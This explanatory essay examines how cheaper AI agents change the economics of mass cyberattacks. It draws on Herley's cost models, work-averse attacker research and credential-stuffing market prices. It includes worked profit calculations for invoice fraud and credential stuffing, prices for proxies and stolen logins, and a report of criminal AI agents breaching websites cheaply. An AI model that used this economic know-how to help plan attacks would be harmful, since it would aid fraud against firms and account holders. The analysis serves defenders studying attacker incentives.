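# How Falling AI Agent Costs Change the Economics of Mass Automated Attacks

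## What does an automated attack cost, and what must it earn?

An automated attack is an attempt, carried out mostly by software, to break into computers or online accounts or to defraud their users. For decades, viruses, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and mass email fraud have reached many millions of people at a tiny cost per person. But these attacks treat every target in much the same way, so a defense that stops one copy usually stops all of them. Breaking into a particular company that had taken some care over security used to require a skilled person's time, and skilled attackers are scarce and expensive.

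AI agents now do some of that skilled work. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal with little human direction. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes agents that identify, organize and carry out attacks without direct human supervision. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) covers a campaign in which one criminal's agents broke into more than 100 companies' websites for roughly $5,000 in AI fees, or about $50 each. At that price, an attacker can profit only if the average break-in earns more than $50.

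That reasoning applies to attackers who want money. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out that people have also attacked computers out of curiosity, for political reasons and to steal secrets for a government. Unlike a spy agency, a criminal needs to make a profit on the average target.

### Three tasks, and what they cost

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley's analysis from Microsoft Research, divides an attack for money into three tasks. The attacker must choose a target, gain access to something of theirs, and turn that access into money. Cash-out means turning access or stolen data into money the criminal can keep.

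Security research has mostly studied how attackers gain access, but the other two tasks, finding viable targets and turning access into cash, can make an attack unprofitable just as easily. A target is viable if it can be breached and will yield more money than the attack costs, and an attacker can't tell from outside which targets are. Stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into cash because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they notice them. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the transfer and send it on in a form that the bank can't undo. Herley thinks the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits this kind of theft.

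An attacker's fixed costs, such as writing or buying the attack software, stay the same however many targets there are. Marginal cost is what one more attempt or target adds. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) built a theory of mass attackers on the gap between the two. Turning a newly discovered software flaw into a working attack costs a great deal up front, while keeping the finished attack running costs almost nothing by comparison. The attacker in their model therefore keeps using the same attack while its victims gradually install the fix, and pays for a new one only when the takings from the old one no longer cover its running costs. In two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec, the researchers found that mass attackers were slow to take up new flaws and preferred the ones that needed little work, which fits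 the model.

An old attack can keep earning money for months because vulnerable systems are repaired slowly. Allodi and colleagues cite a finding that repairs may take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable systems. Their model assumes a constant rate of repair, and at that rate about half of the systems would still be vulnerable after eight weeks.

Most attempts fail, so the cost of a success includes the cost of the failures. If each attempt costs c and a share p of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, at a cost of c/p. A $2 attempt that works one time in a hundred costs $200 per success. Fixed costs F, spread over N attempts, add F/(pN) to the cost of each success, and this amount shrinks as the campaign grows.

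The cost of a successful attack depends on what counts as success. The $50 in the website campaign is a cost per break-in. Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, could not establish how much data the intruders took, let alone what anyone would pay for it. The campaign could look far more expensive if its cost were measured per dollar the intruders kept.

### The profit condition

Herley puts the attacker's requirement in one line:

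E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the expected gain, the average amount an attack brings in, counting the attacks that fail. C is the average cost, including finding viable targets and cashing out as well as getting in. Suppose a fraction p of attacks succeed, each success brings in g, and failures bring in nothing. If c is the cost per attack, leaving fixed costs aside, the condition E{G} > C becomes p·g > c. Each success must therefore bring in more than c/p, the average cost per success.

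Herley gives several reasons why C is too large to ignore, though people often treat it as close to zero. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is. Setup and infrastructure cost money even when a script does the rest. A script that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. Cashing out is hard even when access was cheap. Herley concludes that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort."

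The spam argument is a good one against a cost of exactly zero. It is much less informative about a cost of a few cents or a few dollars, and assessing that requires actual numbers, because the same cost might be plenty to protect one target and do nothing to protect another.

Carlini and colleagues use a simpler version of the same accounts, in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. On this basis they argue that the unreliability of language models is not much of an obstacle to criminals, since an attack loses 10% of its value if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist. Revenue does fall by 10%, but profit can fall by more because costs stay the same, and the effect is greatest for attackers who barely break even. An operation that takes in $100,000 and spends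 $80,000 loses half its profit when its revenue falls by a tenth.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

In a scalable attack the total cost hardly rises as the attacker adds targets. Herley's definition is that doubling the number of targets, N, costs much less than twice as much:

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

Mass phishing is the everyday example. A criminal sends the same deceptive message to everyone on a long list, hoping that a few will hand over a password or a payment. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), which covers a talk by Herley, reports that once the infrastructure is in place, sending 10 million emails costs barely more than sending 5 million.

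A targeted attack needs separate effort for each target, so its cost rises in proportion to their number:

C(N) ∝ N

A fraudster might find out who a firm's suppliers are and who pays its bills, then write to that person in a supplier's name. The next firm has other suppliers and another bookkeeper, so the fraudster has to start again. This succeeds more often than a mass mailing, but as Herley remarked in the talk, "Every attack costs you something." *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the paper behind the talk, concludes that a targeted attacker has to pick victims worth more than the average because the attacker reaches far fewer people.

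Both formulas describe the same cost function, F + mN, under different conditions. F is the fixed cost, m is the marginal cost of one more target, and N is the number of targets. If a phishing campaign has $10,000 of fixed costs and each message costs a hundredth of a cent, five million messages cost $10,500 and ten million cost $11,000. If the fraudster who studies firms has $500 of fixed costs and spends $400 on each firm, fifty firms cost $20,500 and a hundred cost $40,500, nearly double. An attack is scalable as long as mN stays small beside F. Even a tiny m can make mN too large if N is large enough. A charge of one cent per message would add $100,000 to the ten-million-message campaign. Herley mentions an old proposal to fight spam with a small charge of this kind.

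Much scalable crime depends on botnets, networks of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely. NIST's *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes how criminals create them by infecting many users' computers with malicious software. Credential stuffing is scalable too. Software tries usernames and passwords leaked from one site on many others, which works because people reuse passwords. OWASP's *Credential stuffing*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, quotes a comparison of leaks from Sony and the Gawker websites, which found that two-thirds of the people in both leaks had used the same password in both places.

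### An easy attack that loses money

Many attacks are easy to carry out but unprofitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account. This may occasionally work, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

The supplier fraud can have the same result. In an invented case, a fraudster targets 1,000 small firms and spends two hours on each, at $30 an hour, so the work costs $60 per firm and $60,000 in all. One firm in 50 falls for it and pays a false invoice of $4,000. Those 20 payments bring in $80,000, for an apparent profit of $20,000.

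The fraudster must also cash out. The banks reverse half of the payments, which leaves $40,000, and the mules who forward the money keep 40% of that, or $16,000. The expected gain E{G} per firm approached is $40. The cost C is $60 for the work plus $16 for the mules, or $76. The fraudster therefore loses $36 per firm, or $36,000 overall, even though the trick fooled 20 bookkeepers. Each of the ten payments that were not reversed cost $7,600 to obtain and brought in $4,000.

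The scheme was unprofitable because of the price of two hours' work, together with the banks and the money mules. None of the firms needed a good defense to make it unprofitable, although a few with bad defenses did pay.

### When the work on each target becomes cheap

Developers bill for an agent's use of a language model by the token, a unit of text that the model processes, rather than by the hour. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Customers pay for both input and output tokens, including the hidden "reasoning" tokens that some models produce before they answer. A model with a lower price per token may therefore not be cheaper for a given task, because it may use many more tokens to complete it.

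*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of one of the strongest models on public sale, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than the previous version. Suppose an agent reads five million tokens and writes 100,000 during a long task. At those prices, the task costs $44. But an agent mostly rereads its own earlier steps, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from a previous request. If nine-tenths of what the agent reads is stored text, the cost drops to about $9.

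If an agent does the research and writing for the same 1,000 firms at $3 a firm, the other terms don't change. One firm in 50 pays, the banks reverse half and the mules take their 40%. The expected gain per firm is still $40, but the cost falls to $19, made up of $3 for the agent and $16 for the mules. A loss of $36 per firm becomes a profit of $21. The agent doesn't have to be as good as the human fraudster, because the scheme now breaks even if one firm in 400 pays, compared with one in 20 when the work cost $60 per firm.

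This is technically still a targeted attack, because the agent uses separate tokens for each firm and attacking 2,000 firms would cost twice as much as attacking 1,000. But the agent makes each additional firm much cheaper to attack. When people had to do the work, an attack that needed separate work for each target was nearly always too expensive to use on everyone, so it was reasonable to treat the two properties as one. Now an attack can need separate work for each target and still be cheap enough to use widely. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers have almost always had to choose between generic attacks on millions of people and tailored attacks on a few. They expect language models to make tailored attacks on millions possible.

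Agents could also make repeated attempts against a single target more worthwhile. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that worms and botnets scale extremely well but repeat the same attack, so their attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. More identical attempts therefore add almost nothing. If agents can make each attempt really different from the last, or learn from the failures, further attempts could raise the chance of success.

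Making more attempts does not by itself make an automated attack profitable. If an attempt costs $4 and works one time in a thousand, each success costs $4,000 on average, whether the attacker tries a thousand times or a million. If each target is worth $500, a larger campaign just loses more money. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attacks remain economically viable even at low success rates because attackers can make so many attempts, but the cost of an attempt must also have fallen by a larger proportion than the success rate.

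The three tasks don't have to get cheaper together. Language models can help with parts of cash-out, such as finding valuable items in stolen data. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. A language model found over 600, with far fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. They calculated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. But cheaper tokens may do little to help an attacker recruit a mule or get a transfer past a bank's fraud department.

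When agents make the work on each target cheap, the effect depends largely on how many targets escaped in the past because they were hard to break into, and how many because they weren't worth two hours of anyone's time.

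## Why did most people and firms escape attack while attackers were human?

When about two billion people were online, Herley asked in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" Most of those people neglected even basic precautions, and most came to little harm. That is hard to explain if a person's security is only as good as its weakest point, because nearly everyone has a weak point.

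Most people and firms escaped attack partly because attackers were so few. Herley points out that even if there had been two million cybercriminals, about a third of the number of software developers at the time, internet users would have outnumbered them 1,000 to one. Attackers who had to deal with people one at a time could not have reached most of them, so those who wanted money had to choose targets who would bring in enough to justify the effort.

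### Reach and value

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares a bulk spammer with an attacker who has the same budget but targets people individually. In a documented spam campaign, 350 million emails brought in $2,800. If the campaign broke even, it cost $2,800, which would pay for 386 hours of work at the minimum wage. An attacker who spends an hour on each target could therefore reach 386 people on the same budget.

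In the paper, an attacker's takings are R = N·Y·V, where N is the number of people reached, Y is the yield (the fraction who become victims) and V is the average value of a victim. The targeted attacker reaches fewer people than the spammer, so to take as much he needs a higher yield, more valuable victims, or both. If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted attacker's victims are worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attacker still needs ten times the spammer's yield.

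Writing a more convincing message rarely makes up for reaching far fewer people. The paper cites a finding that 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% for personalized ones. That is a 4.5-fold improvement, while the spammer above reached about 900,000 times as many people as the targeted attacker. But real spam succeeds far less often than 16% of the time, so a targeted attacker could improve on it by much more than 4.5 times. The paper also cites a yield of eight buyers per 100 million pharmacy spam emails, or 28 from 350 million. If a victim is worth the same to both attackers, the one with 386 targets would also need 28 victims, or about 7%, to earn as much. A good con artist might manage that, and the paper describes it as possible but hard.

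Profiting from targeted attacks would also get harder over time. Mass attackers flood the market with whatever they steal, so its price falls. The spammer can send more emails to compensate, but an hour of the targeted attacker's time costs as much as before. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth more than average. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that this is possible only if some targets are worth much more than others and the attacker can tell which ones they are.

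Wealth and fame are highly concentrated, so human attackers could focus on a few valuable targets and leave most people alone. According to the paper, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. That figure seems low, but the argument holds as long as most people have below-average wealth.

The spammer also could not have profitably tailored the messages. That campaign earned $0.000008 per email, so even a 4.5-fold improvement in yield would have justified spending only a few thousandths of a cent more on each one, too little to cover researching a stranger.

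### Protected by other people's caution

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues that someone who attacks a whole population faces a "sum-of-effort" defense. The attacker pays for failed attacks as well as successful ones, so the profit depends on everybody's precautions taken together. Engineers often describe a defense as a chain that fails at its weakest link, which is a fair description when one determined attacker targets one victim.

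Suppose a trick costs $5 per person to try, works on one person in 500 and earns $1,000 each time it works. In a population of a million, 2,000 people would fall for it and lose a total of $2 million. But trying it on everyone would cost $5 million, so a criminal seeking profit would not attempt it, and the 2,000 would never learn that they were vulnerable. If the population were careless enough for one person in 100 to fall for the trick, it would bring in $10 million. The same 2,000 people would then be robbed, along with 8,000 others, even though their own habits had not changed.

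An attacker could still make the trick pay by finding the 2,000 first and leaving everyone else alone.

### How well an attacker has to choose

Herley calculated how well an attacker must be able to tell viable targets from the rest. Let d be the viable fraction of a population of N, and let T be the fraction of attacks that must pay off for the attacker to break even. If an attack costs $50 and a viable target yields $1,000, T is 1 in 20.

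The attacker looks at whatever shows from outside, such as a person's occupation or address, and attacks the targets that seem promising. Suppose this method picks out a fraction tp of the viable targets (the true positive rate) and a fraction fp of all the others (the false positive rate). The attacker then makes d·tp·N attacks that pay and (1 − d)·fp·N that don't. To break even, the share that pay must be at least T:

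d·tp / (d·tp + (1 − d)·fp) ≥ T

Rearranging gives:

tp/fp ≥ [T/(1 − T)] · [(1 − d)/d]

When T and d are both small, the terms 1 − T and 1 − d are close to 1, which leaves Herley's result:

tp/fp ≥ T/d

Suppose one target in 10,000 is viable (d = 0.0001) and one attack in 20 must pay (T = 0.05). Then T/d is 500, so the attacker needs to find signs that are about 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest (526 without the approximation). Among a million firms, 100 would be viable. An attacker who correctly picked out 50 of them could mistakenly attack at most 950 of the other 999,900 and still have one attack in 20 pay.

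Herley compares this with medical tests, which draw on decades of work and millions of cases. By the figures Herley cites, mammograms detect 94% of cancers and give a false alarm for 6.5% of healthy patients. An attacker who could recognize viable firms that reliably would find 94 of the 100, but would also list about 65,000 firms that weren't viable. Only about one attack in 690 would be profitable.

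A more selective attacker could improve the ratio by keeping only the most promising names, but would miss more of the viable targets. With an example method in Herley's paper, if one target in 100,000 is viable and one attack in ten must pay off, the attacker would attack fewer than 1% of the viable targets. So when viable targets become rarer, there are fewer to find and the attacker can profitably attack a smaller share of them. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the published version of the paper, says that a tenfold fall in the density of viable targets generally cuts the attacker's return by more than a factor of ten. The attacker also needs a large collection of past victims to learn what a viable target looks like, which makes it hard to get started.

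One of Herley's illustrations overstates the effect. Herley says that if signs give an attacker a 90% chance of finding a viable target when one in 100 targets is viable, the same signs would give only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is viable. The 0.09% figure relies on an approximation that fails when the starting chance is as high as 90%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, gives about 0.9%. At that rate, an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts to break even would still lose heavily.

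Herley advises worrying less about attacks for which viable targets are rare, hard to recognize or hard to turn into money. One example is spying on someone's screen or keyboard from nearby. Herley guesses that one target in 100,000 would be viable, which makes T/d 5,000 for an attacker who needs one success in 20. Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to choose targets. The values of d in these examples are guesses or illustrations, so the derivation shows how strongly an attacker's profit depends on d, but not what d was for any real crime.

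### Attackers who avoid work

Attackers also mostly left obscure software alone, even though it tends to have weaker defenses, because popular software was a better investment. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less to develop than an attack on one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less.

Attackers ignored most known flaws, even in popular software. Allodi and colleagues cite research that found web attackers using only about 100 of 50,000 reported vulnerabilities. They model attackers as work-averse, with no reason to pay for a new exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) while the old one still earns enough.

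In the model, there are N machines, a fraction θ of them has the flaw, and owners fix it at a rate λ. After time t, the number still open to attack is:

N·θ·e^(−λt)

If N is a million and θ is 20%, the attacker starts with 200,000 vulnerable machines. If owners repair 90% of them in six months, 20,000 are left by then. Suppose a new exploit costs C to write and would raise the share of machines within reach from θ to θ′. The attacker puts off writing it as long as:

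C/(rN) > [δ/(λ + δ)] · (θ′ − θ)

r is the average revenue from a machine, and δ is the discount rate, or how much less the attacker values money that arrives later. The left side is the cost of the exploit relative to the revenue that the whole population of machines could bring in. The right side is the extra reach, reduced to account for repairs and delay.

The researchers drew three main predictions from this. Mass attackers should use only one exploit for each version of a program, because exploiting a second flaw in the same version would reach hardly any new machines, leaving θ′ − θ close to zero. They should prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, because C is lower. They should also be slow to take up new flaws, waiting more than 100 days at ordinary discount rates.

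To test the predictions, the researchers used data from more than a million computers running Symantec's security products, with up to three years of attacks on each. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's title are records of pairs of attacks, one following the other on the same machines. The data contained only 1,573 different signatures.

In all four categories of software, the later attack mostly used the same flaw as the earlier one. A new flaw became more likely than the old one only after about 800 days. When the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the study, Allodi, Massacci and Williams estimated that attackers took three to four years to replace their exploits completely.

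The evidence supported the prediction of one exploit per version less clearly. Results for server software were mixed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In version 7 of the Internet Explorer browser, attackers used two different flaws. But the code for one exploit was largely a rearranged copy of the other, so the extra exploit took almost no work to write, and the model predicts that attackers will use both in that case.

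The researchers also estimated how the number of machines that received both attacks varied with features of the later attack, controlling for country, type of user and exposure to attacks. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages. The robust regression gives less weight to unusual cases.

| Feature of the later attack | Ordinary regression | Robust regression |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional year after the earlier attack | −9% | −7% |
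| The flaw is easy to exploit | −37% | −27% |
| The flaw has a high impact on the machine | +27% | +14% |
| The flaw has a higher impact than the earlier one | −19% | −8% |

The researchers explain the link between easy flaws and fewer machines by arguing that a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to cover its cost. The signs in the table all match the model's predictions, but this is an indirect test. The ordinary regression explains only 13% of the variation, some of the signs reverse without the adjustments for country and user, and with over two million records even tiny effects are statistically significant. The finding that attackers kept using the same flaws for years is better evidence.

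The delay may have had causes other than work aversion. Perhaps only a handful of people could write exploits, and they had no time to write more. Or criminals may have struggled to find suppliers for the various parts of an attack. Allodi and colleagues doubt that there were so few exploit writers, because several sellers competed in underground markets, but they couldn't rule it out with these data. Whatever the cause, defenders who were slow to fix a newly discovered flaw often escaped attack.

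### Scarcity as a planning assumption

Many firms ran their security as if they expected to escape attack. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call them "trailing-edge organizations": firms that depend on old software, employ too few security staff and install fixes late. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

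Murphy and Stone infer that the people running these firms didn't expect an attack, or didn't expect it to do much damage. They think firms were broadly right to expect to be left alone, because many possible attacks weren't worth an attacker's trouble. But low spending doesn't prove that a firm had made this calculation. As they acknowledge, it could also result from inertia, and a firm rarely pays for the harm a breach does to its customers.

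They also explain why there weren't more attackers. Someone with the necessary skills could often earn a comfortable living at a technology company without risking arrest. Turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, according to research they cite. The ransomware group Conti advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training, which suggests it would have attacked more victims if it had found the staff.

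The term "attacker scarcity" comes from *Offense at Scale*, a 2026 article by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. It refers to the assumption that skilled attackers are too few and too costly to use against most targets. Irregular gives the example of a 50-person software company, which runs little risk of an expert intrusion even if its defenses are poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. Large companies also benefit from this scarcity, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

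Irregular says that many security programs are "implicitly calibrated" to a scarcity of attackers. Their designers expect skilled attackers to be selective and many less skilled ones to get stuck, and rely on periodic reviews to catch the few who get through. Irregular gives no survey to support this. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* also treats expertise in finding and exploiting flaws as rare.

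Small firms received the same phishing emails and viruses as everyone else, and needed defenses against them. But a capable attacker rarely spent a day on any particular small firm.

### Spies, saboteurs and ransomware

The theory explains much less about attackers who aren't seeking profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts a criminal who spreads attacks over many easy targets with a state preparing to cause disruption, which hardly cares about the cost. In its model, costs steer most attacks away from the technology that many financial firms share, but they don't make the worst attacks any less likely. The paper concludes that past incidents, which were largely criminal and did no lasting damage, reveal little about the risk of a systemic one. This concern applies only if a state or saboteur wants to attack that particular system,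 which is plausible for a payment network but unlikely for a bakery.

The risk of discovery restrains both governments and criminals, regardless of what an attempt costs. A panelist in Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* notes that a failed intelligence operation often exposes sensitive sources and capabilities. For criminals, sending more emails to the same organization may be counterproductive, because if one employee reports a suspicious email, the administrator can block the rest of the campaign.

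The share of targets that are viable for criminals can change. Herley considered bank passwords the best thing to steal from consumers and mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as just another possibility. Carlini and colleagues now describe ransomware as one of the most popular ways to make money from a break-in, because everyone wants their data back. It made many more targets viable while people were still doing the hacking, because a firm may pay to recover files that are worthless to anyone else.

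The Symantec data are from July 2013, long before AI agents, and cover only one security company's customers. They don't include what the attackers earned, so Allodi and colleagues had to use a flaw's technical severity as a stand-in for the money it brought in.

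## What do attacks with stolen passwords earn?

Credential stuffing, which relies on reused passwords, has cost a fraction of a cent per attempt for years, so it is a good example of what happens to a crime when attempts become almost free. Unlike most attacks, it also has published prices, because criminals buy the tools and sell the results on markets that researchers can watch.

*The Economy of Credential Stuffing Attacks* (2019), by Recorded Future, a company that monitors criminal forums, dates the first widespread attacks to late 2014. Criminals opened automated shops for stolen accounts at about that time. Until then, a seller had to approve each deal and deliver the account personally. The shops handled payments and disputes for 10–15% of each sale, so anybody with working logins could become a supplier. Competition cut the average price of an account from over $10 to $1–2. Recorded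 Future thinks the attacks still became more profitable because thieves took over so many more accounts.

### From a leak to a working login

An attacker starts with a list of usernames and passwords, and old lists are often free. For *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues gathered 1.9 billion leaked credentials without buying any, because lists sold privately tend to turn up free later.

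Fresher passwords cost money. Criminals get them from phishing pages or from infostealers, programs that copy the passwords saved on an infected computer. Credentials stolen by infostealers cost $10 on average, according to Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024), an article on Verizon's annual study of data breaches. The phishing service RaccoonO365 charged $355 for 30 days, according to Cloudflare (2026), which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web.

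Thomas, Li and their colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, checked how many of the passwords they had gathered still opened the victim's Google account. They also compared the hijacking rate for those accounts with the rate for a random Google user. A keylogger is a program that records what the victim types.

| How criminals got the password | Matched the current Google password | Odds of hijacking, if it matched |
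|---|---|---|
| Leak from another company | 6.9% | 12 times a random user's |
| Keylogger | 11.9% | 39 times |
| Phishing page | 24.8% | 463 times |

The odds differ so much partly because Google blocks a login from an unfamiliar place or device, or asks for more proof of identity, even if the password is right. Most phishing pages collected the victim's location, which leaked lists rarely include. Knowing the location helps a thief imitate the victim.

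The 6.9% covers only people who had a Google account. On most sites, most people on a leaked list have no account, so the success rate of a credential-stuffing run is usually lower. If a tenth of the people on the list have an account, and 6.9% of those reused the leaked password, about 0.7% of attempts will work.

The attacker also needs software to make the login attempts. Early programs each worked on a single company's site and sold for $50 to $250. By 2019, Recorded Future listed general-purpose programs that were free or cost up to $50. These need a separate settings file for each site. More than 1,000 such files existed for one popular program, Sentry MBA, at $5–20 each.

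A site would soon detect a million login attempts from one internet address, so attackers rent residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary people's home connections. Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide* (2026) cites research that put the median price for a small buyer at about $4 per gigabyte in 2025, down 53% in a year. Karatas's *Cheapest Proxies for Low-Volume* (2026) compares list prices, which range from about $1 to $5.50 per gigabyte for small buyers. The review site Proxyway (2026) counted more than 50 new proxy sellers in 2025, although the major sellers have since stopped their price war. Rayobyte, one of the major sellers, had cut its price to $2 per gigabyte for purchases of 50 to 249 gigabytes, Proxyway reported in 2025. Assuming each login attempt transfers 100 kilobytes, a million attempts would use 100 gigabytes and cost $200 at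 that rate.

Those are the prices of openly advertised services. Criminals also use networks that Google has tried to shut down. One is Ipidea, which more than 550 groups had used in a single week in January, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026). In July, Google acted against another, NetNut, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026).

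Estimates of how many attempts succeed range from 0.2% to 3%. Recorded Future's figure of 1–3% comes from talk on criminal forums, where people selling tools and lists have a reason to exaggerate. The bot-detection company Shape Security estimated 0.2–2%, according to TechRadar's *Prevent credential stuffing attacks through attack cost analysis*, which is undated. The best figure may be one in myNetWatchman's *The Real Economics of Credential Stuffing*, since it rests on a count. At one streaming service, 773 million attempts in a year produced nearly 2 million logins, or about 0.25%. (The article prints 0.0025%, which is 100 times too low.)

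A credential stuffer needs both a leaked password and the username that goes with it. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, found such exact pairs in 1.5% of 21 million logins. Other estimates of leaked password use are much higher. Cloudflare's 2026 report puts the share of human logins with compromised credentials at 63%, and Radwan and Zejnilovic, in *Password reuse is rampant*, found that 41% of successful human logins on sites using Cloudflare's free service in late 2024 involved a leaked password. Radwan and Zejnilovic counted a match if the password alone appeared in a leak, so anyone whose password is "123456" counts, even if none of their own accounts ever leaked.

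When attempts cost this little, attackers don't need to choose their targets carefully. *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing* (Langlois, 2025) examined the records of services that let employees sign in to many work systems with one login. On a typical day, credential stuffing made up 19% of login attempts. The figure was 25% for large companies but still 12% for small ones, which a skilled human attacker would mostly have ignored.

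### The accounts of one run

Suppose an attacker tries a million pairs on one site. Shape Security put the cost of 100,000 attempts at roughly $200, including software, proxies and the credentials themselves, so a million cost about $2,000, or a fifth of a cent each. At the streaming service's success rate of 0.25%, the attacker gets 2,500 working logins. If they all sell at $1.50 each, they bring in $3,750. The shop keeps 15%, which leaves the attacker about $3,188, a profit of about $1,188.

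If N is the number of pairs, s the success rate, v the price of an account, f the shop's commission and C the cost of the run, then:

profit = N·s·v·(1 − f) − C

Setting the profit to zero gives the success rate at which the run breaks even:

s = C / [N·v·(1 − f)] = 2,000 / (1,000,000 × 1.50 × 0.85) ≈ 0.16%

These estimates are rough because their inputs come from different sources and years, and the resale prices date from 2019. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

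| Change | Working logins | Income after commission | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | $3,188 | $1,188 |
| Attempts cost nothing | 2,500 | $3,188 | $3,188 |
| Success rate of 0.2% | 2,000 | $2,550 | $550 |
| Success rate of 1% | 10,000 | $12,750 | $10,750 |
| Success rate of 3% | 30,000 | $38,250 | $36,250 |
| Accounts sell for $1 | 2,500 | $2,125 | $125 |
| Accounts sell for $10 | 2,500 | $21,250 | $19,250 |
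| Half the accounts don't sell | 2,500 | $1,594 | −$406 |

Making attempts free would add only $2,000 to the attacker's profit. The success rate matters more, and the value of an account can matter most because it varies so widely. Shape Security reported resale prices from $2 to $150. At the $50 per account assumed in the myNetWatchman article, a $300 campaign breaks even if only about 0.006% of attempts succeed.

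A typical account is probably worth much less than $50 to a criminal. If buyers could reliably get $50 out of an account, they would bid its price well above $2. The price is presumably low because it takes work to find something valuable in each account and turn it into money, and because many accounts contain nothing worth taking.

Recorded Future's estimate looks too high for the same reason. It estimates that an attacker could spend $550, try 100,000 pairs, succeed with 1% of them and earn at least 20 times the outlay. That is at least $11,000 from 1,000 accounts, or $11 each, which is close to the old price. At $1–2 each, the attacker would need the same success rate on six to eleven sites to earn that much, even before commission. That is possible, because the attacker can try the same list on many sites, but each extra site requires another 100,000 attempts.

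The attacker also has to sell the accounts. Recorded Future found tens of millions for sale at the same time. In the million-pair run, the attacker loses money if fewer than 63% of the compromised accounts sell.

Some attackers use the accounts themselves. Morgan Lewis (2022), a law firm, lists purchases with a saved credit card, theft of gift cards, and phishing that uses the customer's data. In a guest column in Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026), Pam Lindemoen of a retail and hospitality security group says inactive accounts are the biggest single target for takeovers. Nobody is watching these accounts, and thieves spend the loyalty points on hotel rooms or goods they can resell.

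Each account may earn little, but there are many victims. The New York Attorney General's investigators found 1.1 million compromised accounts at 17 companies, according to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Announces 1.1 Million Accounts Compromised in Credential Stuffing* (2022). At $1–2 each, they would have sold for $1.1–2.2 million.

An employee's login can be worth far more than a shopper's. Cloudflare describes brokers who buy bulk data from infostealers, check which logins work and auction access to companies' networks to ransomware groups. Nearly 70% of ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 report didn't pay, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but the median payment among those that did was $139,875. That would buy almost 14,000 sets of stolen credentials at $10 each, not counting the cost of the attack.

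It is less clear how often ransomware attacks begin with a stolen password. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reports that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a credential leak or an infostealer infection in the previous year, half of them within 95 days of the attack. But small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, or about one every 52 days. If organizations that were not hit by ransomware had leaks about as often, most of them would also have had one shortly before any given date.

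By contrast, Verizon's figures show a fall in the share of breaches that began with compromised credentials, from 22% in the 2025 report to 13% in the 2026 one, though Verizon may not have classified breaches the same way in both reports. Criminals still use stolen passwords. Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that credential abuse played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches.

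### What warnings achieved

Sites can block most credential stuffing by requiring a second proof of identity, and users can make a leaked password worthless by changing it. In February 2019, Google released a browser extension that warned people when they logged in with a username and password from a known leak. Nearly 670,000 people installed it within four weeks. Thomas, Pullman and their colleagues found that 26% of the warnings led to a new password and that users chose to ignore another 26%. The rest led to neither during the study. Of the new passwords, 94% were at least as strong as the old ones.

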